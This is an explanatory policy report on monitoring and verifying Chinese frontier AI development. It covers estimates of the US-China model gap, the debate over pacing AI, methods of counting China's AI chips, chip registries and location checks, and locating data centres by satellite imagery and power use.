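# Can governments verify Chinese frontier AI development? Monitoring options and their limits

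## What verification would have to show, and why many say it is not yet possible

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. By the measure of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, American companies have built every leading model since 2023, and Chinese companies have followed some months behind. The US government and its allies want to know how large this gap is, whether it is growing, and what China intends to do with the AI it develops. They already act on rough answers when they set export controls and plan cyber defences. They gained another reason to ask in 2026, when leading AI companies began to say that the industry might have to slow down and that how much it could slow down depended on China.

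Monitoring and verification could both supply answers, but they differ considerably in difficulty. Monitoring is gathering evidence about another state's AI activity, with or without its consent. Verification is checking a specific claim or commitment well enough to act on the result.

### Terms, and an example

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a company runs huge quantities of data through the model and adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. Inference is the use of a trained model to answer questions or do work. Both run on specialised chips, usually in data centres, and the computing power they use is commonly called "compute". Analysts measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it performs. Anyone can download the trained weights of an open-weight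 model and run it themselves. Users of a closed model send requests to the developer's servers and do not receive the weights.

Epoch AI's estimates of training compute are a good example of monitoring. Epoch estimates that Alibaba used about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Qwen3-Max, a model released in September 2025 and available only through Alibaba's servers, and labels the estimate "speculative". For DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, Epoch gives 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and labels the estimate "confident". It gives no figure for DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025. Such estimates are useful even when they are off by a factor of two, because readers mostly want to know roughly how large Chinese training runs are and whether they are growing or shrinking.

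Suppose the United States and China agreed that nobody would train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. (They have agreed to no such limit; the number is only for illustration.) The American government would then need to confirm that no company or agency in China had exceeded it. The Qwen3-Max estimate is little help here, because it concerns a model that Alibaba announced, and an unannounced run leaves no public model to work backwards from. The verifier would instead have to account for the chips and how they were used. An H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might sustain 40% of that in training. At that rate, 70,000 chips reach 10²⁶ FLOP in six weeks, and 10,000 chips reach it in a little over nine months. The verifier therefore needs to know about both large and small sites, and to track their activity over most of a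 year. An error of a factor of two, which was harmless in the Qwen3-Max estimate, could make a breach look like compliance, or compliance look like a breach.

### Four questions of rising difficulty

**What hardware exists?** This is the easiest question to investigate from outside, because chips are physical objects that come from a few suppliers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, recommends starting with compute because large-scale AI needs a lot of it, the hardware is housed in large facilities and can be counted, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

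**A verifier would want to know what the hardware is used for.** Counting chips does not settle this, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one. Confirming a statement such as "this data centre only runs finished models and trains none" requires information from inside the building. The number of chips in a country also does not equal the compute that its companies use. *China's AI runs on American chips* (80,000 Hours, late 2026) describes Tencent renting top chips from the American company Oracle and ByteDance running a cluster in Norway.

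**What can the resulting models do?** Capability here means what a model can do when testers fully draw out its abilities. Outsiders can test a model only if its developer has released it, and then only within limits. Even developers, who have full access, struggle to verify many properties of their own models, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. The board also notes that techniques for reading a model's inner workings are not yet good enough to prove anything to another party.

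A model that finds flaws in software can help a company repair its products or help an intelligence service break into someone else's. The Board says one thing that could be verified is whether a system is in use in a particular field, such as health care or the military. That would show how the system is used now, but not what a government or company plans to do with it. Those plans depend partly on decisions that nobody has made yet, which no measurement of chips or models can reveal.

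### The Chinese developers and their distance from the frontier

Six companies make most of the Chinese models that American analysts worry about. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance (which owns TikTok) are large technology groups that also have other businesses. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) are start-ups that are small by American standards. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government.

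DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with R1, a cheap model that came close to the best American ones, and previewed V4 in April 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August, and Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max in July. Also in July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached third place worldwide in the firm Artificial Analysis's model rankings. By mid-September, Kimi K3 had dropped to ninth as American companies released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Most Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, so foreign governments can examine those models without asking Beijing.

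Several estimates put China's best models about six to eight months behind America's best. 80,000 Hours estimates a gap of six and a half months in late 2026, across dozens of tests. Epoch found an average lag of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, ranging from four to 14. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. It later judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which is about six months older.

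Whether the gap is widening or narrowing is much less clear than its size. CAISI's data show it widening, while Artificial Analysis finds it roughly constant. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out this discrepancy and remarked that the American agency probably has a political agenda. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the gap on cyber tasks had narrowed to 4–7 months, from 6–10 months for most of 2025; NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that finding as if it covered AI in general. According to Inc. Russia, Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models only about 3% behind on benchmark scores in the autumn, compared with 15% earlier in the year. These percentages don't measure time, though, and a small difference in score can hide a long delay when the leading models are all close to full marks. Tom's Hardware's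 *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from November 2026, predicts that the lag will grow to as much as nine months because of tighter American rules on renting chips to Chinese firms and new defences against distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

All of these figures come from comparing models that testers can access, so they exclude any that DeepSeek or Alibaba runs only internally.

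### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) called China's progress toward frontier models one of the biggest unknowns in AI security. That week, leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had warned that AI models that dramatically accelerate cyber threats were only months away. The worry then was mainly about defence, because a country prepares differently if it expects an adversary to have a capability in six months rather than two years.

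On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies, including chief executives, published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Its only request is that the US government support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, which is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that the signatories did not ask for a pause. They argued that neither a pause nor anything milder is currently an option, because the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). By mid-September the statement had nearly 1,400 signatures.

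Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described AI companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer a general slowdown to a race, but a company that slows down alone falls behind. Countries face the same dilemma, and verification could ease it. If Washington could see that Chinese laboratories had slowed down, and Beijing could see the same of American ones, neither would have to race for fear that the other was racing in secret.

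Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in his 12 September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that pacing in the democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes" (quoted by Zilan Qian, a scholar of Chinese AI at the research centre GovAI, in the newsletter ChinaTalk). If American companies slow by more than that lead, Amodei argues, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

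If American laboratories are six and a half months ahead of China, they could slow down by about that much before China caught up, assuming China kept its previous pace. A four-month lead, the low end of several estimates, would allow a much shorter delay, and a nine-month lead would allow more than twice as long as a four-month one. The published estimates differ by about as much as the length of the slowdown under discussion.

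### The argument that no workable framework exists

Writers on the subject tend to make the case against verification in pieces. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Decisions on export controls, defence and slowing AI development depend on knowing how far China has got.
2. Public evidence, together with what governments can collect on their own, covers only part of this.
3. No agreement gives the United States or its allies access to the rest.
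4. So there is no workable framework for verifying Chinese frontier AI development.

Amodei's essay relies on the first premise. So did David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, when he put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Anthropic had made a broader version of the case in May, in a paper on what the US-China competition might look like by 2028. The company argued that democracies must lead in AI, that they have a substantial advantage in compute, and that policy should avoid giving that advantage away.

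Qian doubts the premise that measured progress drives decisions at all. Evaluations put Chinese models behind throughout the past year, yet people in Washington kept saying that China was catching up or about to win. When Qian asked there how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. If Qian is right, a better estimate of the lag would change decisions less than the premise implies. This seems a fair account of how officials behave now, but it does not show that they could sensibly ignore the lag when deciding to slow down.

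Two other objections concern the reasoning behind the premise. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* disputes Anthropic's assumption that the contest will be decided within about two years. In a longer contest, a lead of a few months matters less. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* disputes the assumption that China's speed is fixed. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have weaker models to distil from and less advanced algorithms to steal, so they would slow down too. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that distillation closes roughly half the gap between American and Chinese models. If that is right, Amodei's budget is larger than the measured lag suggests, though how much larger depends on how well Chinese developers could replace what they now copy.

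The second premise has broad support, and the disagreement is over how much is missing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board holds that developers' reports on themselves cannot replace outside checks. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, observe that much of the best information about what drives AI progress stays inside companies. They are writing about American companies, and the US government can hardly expect to know more about Chinese ones.

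Even so, unilateral monitoring has produced a good deal of evidence. CAISI has tested several Chinese models without needing Beijing's permission. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models, which is a claim about conduct, not just test scores. The argument that verification is not yet possible is weakest for hardware and released models, and strongest for unreleased models and intent.

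The third premise is hard to dispute as a description of the present. The two governments have opened a dialogue on AI, but American inspectors have no right to enter Chinese laboratories. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that Beijing also rejected the September calls to slow down and that its foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering". Singer attributes this to current geopolitics and thinks China's position may change once its companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

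The argument supports the conclusion that no verification framework is in place today, but it would need a further premise about technology or politics to show that nobody could build one soon. It also fails to separate decisions that need only monitoring from those that need verification. A government can adjust export controls or prepare its cyber defences based on monitoring with wide margins of error, because it acts alone and can correct itself later. A mutual limit on AI development would require verification.

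### How close the tools are

Singer writes that "the science of verification is nascent". He says it is not yet clear what is technically possible or most useful, and he wants governments and companies to invest in finding out. Fist and colleagues take a similar view. They want faster work on verification technology, and they want the United States to extend its lead over China in the meantime, to allow more time to manage the risks.

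*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), published in AI Frontiers a week after the July letter, is more confident. It proposes that each country place human inspectors inside the other's laboratories, with permission to read internal records, which would need no new invention. Sceptics say an agreement has to wait for years of research, because states would refuse any monitoring that exposed their companies' secrets, and the monitoring technology that protects secrets cannot yet withstand a state determined to defeat it. The article would instead accept the loss of secrecy, which it considers minor because states can already steal most of what AI companies know.

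That is a serious answer to the technical objection, but it makes the third premise more important. Beijing would have to admit American inspectors to its most valuable companies, and Washington would have to admit Chinese inspectors to its own. Inspectors would also see only the laboratories they knew about, so the proposal still relies on chip records, satellite images and electricity data to rule out large hidden projects.

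Some engineers think the protective technology is closer than sceptics allow. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware firm Amodo, states that verifying rules on AI development is possible. Amodo is building a pilot system on a rack of Nvidia chips. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to break such mechanisms and publishes the failures. Both firms have a commercial interest in the field, and a single rack is far smaller than a national stock of chips. Amodo also asks governments and companies which claims they most want to check, so the specification is still undecided and the engineering is unfinished.

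The UN Scientific Advisory Board found no consensus among the experts on whether verification built into chips could work between rival states. The most optimistic estimated that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic thought it impossible.

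## Counting China's AI chips

Outsiders can estimate how many AI chips China has without Beijing's permission, because chips leave traces in company accounts, customs records and court cases. This is part of compute accounting, which means estimating or auditing how many AI chips exist, who holds them and how the holders use them. For a whole country it comes down to a sum:

compute available to China = legal imports + smuggled chips + domestic production + chips rented abroad − retired chips

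Chips differ so much in speed that a raw count would mislead, so analysts convert each type into H100-equivalents by dividing its maximum speed by that of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses the rated speed for 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format in which an H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second.

The most detailed public attempt at the sum is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by the analyst Aqib Zakaria. Zakaria relied mainly on data up to the end of 2025 and reached these figures, in H100-equivalents:

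| Source of chips | Central estimate | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Nvidia and AMD filings |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Court cases, press investigations |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Chinese company reports, shipment estimates |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Tender documents, reports on data centres |
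| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

Zakaria does not subtract chips that have burned out. This probably has little effect on the count so far, because the oldest chips, which Chinese firms bought before October 2022, make up only about 2% of the total.

### Legal imports

Legal sales are the easiest item to estimate because Nvidia and AMD are public companies, and analysts can use their filings. From 2022 Nvidia also designed special models for China to comply with American export controls, so analysts can attribute those sales to China with some confidence. Chinese firms bought about 1.5 million of the last of these models, the H20, before Washington restricted it in April 2025, but ChinaTalk converts them to only 224,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk also notes that this conversion ignores the H20's very fast memory, and that the H20 is arguably better than an H100 for running finished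 models.

Legal imports could grow quickly if both governments allowed it. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced it would approve sales of Nvidia's H200, which McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, describes as the most powerful AI chip the US had ever cleared for China. Beijing then told its AI companies to hold off on buying it, according to 80,000 Hours. In 2026 Chinese firms instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards meant for gaming and design, which fall just under the export limits. Zakaria's list of legal purchases does not include them.

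### Smuggled chips

Estimates of smuggling start from cases investigators have uncovered. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds up the public allegations from 2024 and 2025 and reaches nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for most of this total. American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

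The allegations could overstate the flow, because some of these chips may never have reached China. The Supermicro indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of servers there. The allegations could also understate the flow, because investigators don't detect all diversion. Epoch guesses that they have detected about a quarter of it, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its plausible range is 10% to 80% (a footnote gives 60% as the upper end). With these corrections, the estimate becomes 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a plausible range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

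Epoch also makes an estimate from the buyers' side. It multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (204 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers. This gives about 700,000. Epoch's combined estimate from the two methods is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The two methods roughly agree, which is some reassurance, but both rely on press investigations and they use several of the same cases.

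Other estimates are lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk built on that figure to reach its 452,000 for both years. Much of the difference from Epoch's estimate comes from assumptions about which chip models were smuggled. Epoch thinks about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, and one Blackwell B200 counts as roughly two and a half H100s. A single disclosure can also change an estimate substantially. Zakaria's model gave 240,000 for 2025 before the Supermicro case became public and 312,000 afterwards.

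Trade statistics can provide evidence of smuggling even when no one is caught. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Such gaps can also have innocent causes, such as goods travelling through a third port. But 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80% after Malaysia began requiring export permits for AI chips. That drop fits the smuggling explanation, though the trade may have moved elsewhere rather than stopped.

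Procurement records can even identify the buyers, which none of the aggregate estimates can do. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of these institutions have ties to the government and the defence industry. Fifty-six chips are negligible in a national total.

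Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has maintained that there is "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but Jeffrey Kessler, an under secretary at the US Commerce Department, contradicted him, according to Quartz. The Supermicro indictment makes Huang's claim hard to defend, whatever the true volume of diversion.

### Chips made in China

Huawei makes most of China's domestic AI chips. It assembles each of its Ascend chips from logic dies, which do the calculations, and memory, which feeds them data. The best chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which China struggles to make. Epoch AI uses this shortage to estimate Huawei's output, in part by working out how many chips each source of memory could support. For 2026 it arrives at:

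- 750,000 chips with slower memory that Chinese factories can supply (a number that Epoch takes from a press report of Huawei's plans);
- 430,000 with HBM that Huawei stockpiled from South Korea's Samsung before export controls took effect, or smuggled in 2025;
- 240,000 with HBM from the Chinese manufacturers CXMT and XMC;
- 80,000 with other smuggled HBM.

The total is 1.5 million chips, up from an estimated 800,000 in 2025. Most are weaker than an H100, so they come to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to ship in the same year. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei itself expects to ship 1.5 million. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion. This also suggests that shipments will grow, but one can't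 calculate the number of chips from revenue without knowing their prices.

ChinaTalk counts nine other Chinese makers, led by Alibaba's chip arm, T-Head. Together they add about 204,000 H100-equivalents to Huawei's 701,000 in the table above.

How well these chips work is less certain than how many there are. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even though Huawei sent engineers to help, and it went back to Nvidia. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, so an H100-equivalent of Ascend chips probably performs worse than an actual H100, at least for training.

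### Chips rented abroad

Rented chips are the largest and least certain item in the sum, at about a million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's estimate. Zakaria added up the known projects, the largest of which is a cluster that ByteDance uses in Johor, Malaysia, and then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered ones. He asked the four big American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, but none would tell him.

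*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts from supply, estimating that of about 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, some 9 million are available to rent. This indicates how much Chinese customers could rent, but it barely narrows the estimate of how much they actually use.

Rented chips abroad seem more useful for large training runs than Zakaria suggests. Zakaria's concern is the delay in sending data over long distances, but developers can avoid most of that delay by taking the data to the chips. In 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, four Chinese engineers carried hard drives full of training data to Malaysia in suitcases, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it.

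Companies can also lose access to rented chips much faster than to chips they own. Tom's Hardware reports that tighter American rules on renting had left Asian data centres with spare capacity by November 2026. A figure based on 2025 data may therefore already overstate the number of rented chips, even though domestic production is raising the total.

### How far the totals agree

Excluding rentals, ChinaTalk's figures imply that China had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch's report on smuggling implies a similar total, though in different proportions. It equates 300,000 allegedly smuggled chips with a quarter of China's legal and domestic supply, which puts that supply at about 1.2 million. Epoch's own estimate of smuggling adds another 660,000. The two analyses are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk took many of its figures on legal sales and Huawei from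 Epoch.

A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025 (a petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ operations). This equals about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, close to the outside estimates, if the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, but only half as many if it is for 8-bit. A declaration like this would be no use under an agreement unless the two sides had first settled on a unit.

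Estimates of China's share of world compute differ partly because they count different things. Epoch AI's customs-based estimate, which counts chips that ended up in China, is about 10% since 2022. ChinaTalk's total, which includes rentals, is about 14% of the 20 million worldwide. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives about 15%.

Another way to test a total is to ask how much compute China needs. In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino added up the chatbots, business software, surveillance systems and other services that Chinese chips must run. He worked without seeing Zakaria's result and also reached 2.8 million. The steps were:

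1. Running all these services takes about 237,000 H100-equivalents at any moment.
2. Chips that serve users are busy about 55% of the time, so the services need about 431,000.
3. Training needs another 128,000 or so, for a minimum of about 558,000.
4. Only about 20% of all the chips China has bought are at work at a given moment, so the full stock is five times the minimum.

Most of the total comes from the last step, so the match is less impressive than it looks. Using 30% instead of 20% lowers the answer to 1.9 million, and using 10% raises it to 5.6 million. Corvino also seems to allow for idle chips twice, since he already raised the figure for services to cover them in the second step. Dividing the 237,000 working chips directly by 20% would have given a stock of about 1.2 million before allowing for training. His exercise is better evidence that China's stock is in the low millions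 than that it is close to 2.8 million.

Adding up known sites gives a still lower figure. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) compared countries using Epoch's data on AI clusters, and treated the Chinese numbers as a lower bound because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. They left China out of their chart of planned clusters.

### What "16 times" compares

The most quoted comparison between the two countries comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank behind the previous section's estimate of distillation's effect, and is set out in a ChinaTalk article on how an American slowdown would affect China. IFP estimated that the top American laboratories have access to about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. It then used the historical relationship between compute and capability to estimate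 an expected American lead of about 13 months, before any effect of distillation.

80,000 Hours presents the same number as the ratio between the two countries' total computing power, but the national figures don't support that reading. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the US and 10% to China, a ratio of about seven to one. Both numbers can be right if China's chips are spread more thinly across state bodies, smaller companies and services such as video recommendations, leaving its leading laboratories a smaller share.

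Company-level figures also show a large gap between the US and China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Google alone has around 5 million H100-equivalents, more than the upper end of ChinaTalk's range for all of China. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*.

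The number 16 still needs a wide margin of error, because outsiders struggle to estimate how much compute even an American laboratory uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts Google DeepMind at between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Google is a public company in an open society, but outsiders cannot see how it divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products. The same difficulty applies to Alibaba and Tencent, which disclose less.

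### From chips to training runs

A count of chips sets a limit on how large a model a country could train. The formula is:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of the peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100% because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Take a cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

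100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

(The 10¹⁵ is roughly an H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is commonly used for training. The chip is twice as fast in 8-bit.) This total is about 20 times Epoch's estimate for Qwen3-Max and three times the illustrative limit of 10²⁶ FLOP from the previous section.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that China had 1.5 million such chips and that a verifier's count could be off by 20%. The error would be 300,000 chips, enough for three clusters of the size just described, each able to break the limit within a month. Published estimates are much less precise. Epoch's estimate for smuggled chips alone has a range 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, enough for thirteen such clusters. In practice, many smuggled chips sit in small batches, and ChinaTalk doubts how usable they are in large clusters, since Nvidia would not service them. But a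 verifier could not rely on that when checking a limit that China had a motive to break.

Even a perfect count of China's chips could not rule out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The hypothetical stock of 1.5 million chips could do that much computation in about two days if all of them could work on one task. No company could run them that way, but the calculation shows that such a run would use only about half a percent of the stock's annual capacity. A verifier therefore also has to watch individual sites.

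The same errors matter much less for judging whether export controls are working. If smuggling brought in 290,000 H100-equivalents, it was a secondary source of China's compute, and if it brought in 1.6 million, it supplied most of it. Either figure would justify some enforcement, and the difference mainly affects how much.

### Registries and location verification

Governments could replace some of this estimation with records. A chip registry would list individual chips with their owners and locations, and owners would have to update it whenever they sold or moved a chip. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) takes a partial step towards a registry by drafting additions to American export regulations that would create a notification requirement for AI chips. In the Megaspeed case, suspicion arose from comparing the processors the company had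 imported with those Nvidia found at its sites. A registry would make that comparison routine for every large buyer.

A registry depends on honest entries, so proposals often pair it with location verification, in which the chip supplies evidence of where it is. In the most discussed version, a trusted server sends the chip a random number and measures how long the chip takes to sign it with a secret key and return it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from a chip no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A slow connection can make a chip look farther away than it is, but the limit on signal speed prevents a distant chip from looking close. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is still near its declared site in, say, Malaysia. It would not pinpoint a missing chip, though the chip's failure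 to answer would be a warning. All of this assumes that nobody has extracted the secret key.

The main bill on the subject in Congress is the Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025. Under it, advanced chips could not be exported without a way to verify their location, and exporters would have to report signs of diversion. In 2026 supporters were still urging Congress to pass it, along with the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to chips that foreign customers use over the internet. That act would work alongside rules requiring cloud companies to identify their customers.

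Neither a registry nor location verification would cover chips that China makes itself. Both rely on American authority over Nvidia, AMD and the companies that buy from them. Huawei needs no American export licence to sell an Ascend chip in Shenzhen, so Washington cannot make it register the chip or build in a way to locate it. Graphics cards that fall under the export limits could also be left out, depending on how Congress defined the products covered. These tools would reduce the uncertainty about smuggling and some of the uncertainty about rentals, but not the uncertainty about domestic production unless Beijing agreed to something similar.

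### Whether export controls make China harder to see

American export controls may make China's AI chips harder to count. A chip that Nvidia sells legally to a Chinese company appears in public accounts, but if export controls prevent the sale, the company may buy a smuggled chip or a Huawei one instead. After Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, the Financial Times found that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion worth of chips in about three months. On 16 November 2026, Washington said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan described China as trying to localise nearly every major segment of the chip supply chain in response to the controls.

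The counterargument is that chip production is concentrated and therefore observable. China has one leading foundry, SMIC, and one dominant producer of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), CXMT. Their factories are large and depend on specialised equipment. Epoch AI derived about half of its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from memory supply. The other half came from a report of Huawei's plans, so the estimate's match with the number of chips Huawei reportedly expects to ship is only weak confirmation. The US could probably make a better estimate with its own intelligence. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) already tracks the wider industry in this way, covering the logic, memory and packaging capacity that leading chip designers use.

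Both arguments seem partly right, judging by the ranges in ChinaTalk's count. The high estimate is about 1.4 times the low one for legal imports, two times for domestic production and seven times for smuggled chips. The national total therefore becomes somewhat harder to estimate when Chinese companies replace legal imports with Huawei chips, and easier when they replace smuggled chips. Domestic production may also become easier to estimate from 2027. Epoch expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign memory in 2026, after which output will depend mostly on how much memory CXMT can make and smugglers can bring in. Several smaller Chinese chipmakers plan to list on stock exchanges, and their prospectuses should reveal more about shipments.

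Estimates of factory output cannot show where the chips go. Nvidia's records and American courts provide some information about who received Nvidia's chips. But an outside analyst might know to within a factor of two how many Ascend chips Huawei made in a year and still have no idea which were in commercial data centres and which in military ones.

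## Finding data centres by satellite and power use

AI chips need a building with a large electricity supply and a way to remove heat. Large buildings of this kind are easy to spot from above, so satellites and power data give governments a second way to find the chips, even when nobody knows who bought them. Governments can use these methods without Beijing's permission. Arms-control specialists call such tools, which also include signals interception, national technical means. A verifier would use them to measure known sites and for the much harder task of finding deliberately hidden ones.

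### What a data centre looks like from outside

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists the features that, in combination, distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory:

- **Cooling equipment.** Rectangular units with fans on top stand on the roof or around the building.
- **Backup generators.** These are usually diesel units in a row along one side, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks.
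- **A substation.** This connects the site to the grid. American substations stand in the open, but Chinese ones often sit inside a plain rectangular building with cables coming out of it.

Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide frequent, free images that are coarse but good enough to show when builders clear land and put on roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit takes commercial images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less. Epoch's analysts usually learn of a site from a company announcement, a news report or a social media post, none of which a secret project would provide. They then use images to locate and measure the site. For example, they found one group of Amazon data centres after reading which Mississippi county it was in and searching there for buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

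Heat is another possible signal. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a site drawing 140 megawatts (MW) has to release about 140 MW of heat. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes infrared imaging as particularly promising for concealed sites because this heat is difficult to mask. The method has little track record so far. Epoch sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell whether a site is running, but a foreign government could not openly fly drones over Inner Mongolia. The published estimates for Chinese sites rely on visible-light images.

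A government could also look for a data centre's pattern of electricity use. Most offices and shops use much less power at night, while a data centre draws a high and nearly constant load. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges and some factories do the same. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the US alone, some with a capacity of up to 500 MW. The electricity readings also belong to the utility. Wasil and colleagues suggest obtaining them through espionage, or using devices that measure activity on the grid. A single training run would be too small to stand out in national electricity totals. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s, the illustrative limit used earlier, would take about 100 gigawatt-hours, or roughly 0.001% of the electricity China uses in a year.

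Construction records fill some of the gaps. In the United States, companies need air-quality permits for diesel generators, and the applications often give the number of generators and the power of each. Chinese records are less complete, but outsiders have used investment approvals, tenders, corporate filings and local government announcements to help identify sites.

### From cooling fans to chips

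Once analysts have located a site, they can work from its cooling to its power and from its power to its chips. Epoch's method has three steps:

1. Count the cooling units and measure their fans. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products converts these measurements into cooling capacity.
2. Divide by a small overhead to get IT power, which is the power that the computing equipment can draw. The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting.
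3. Divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network.

At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

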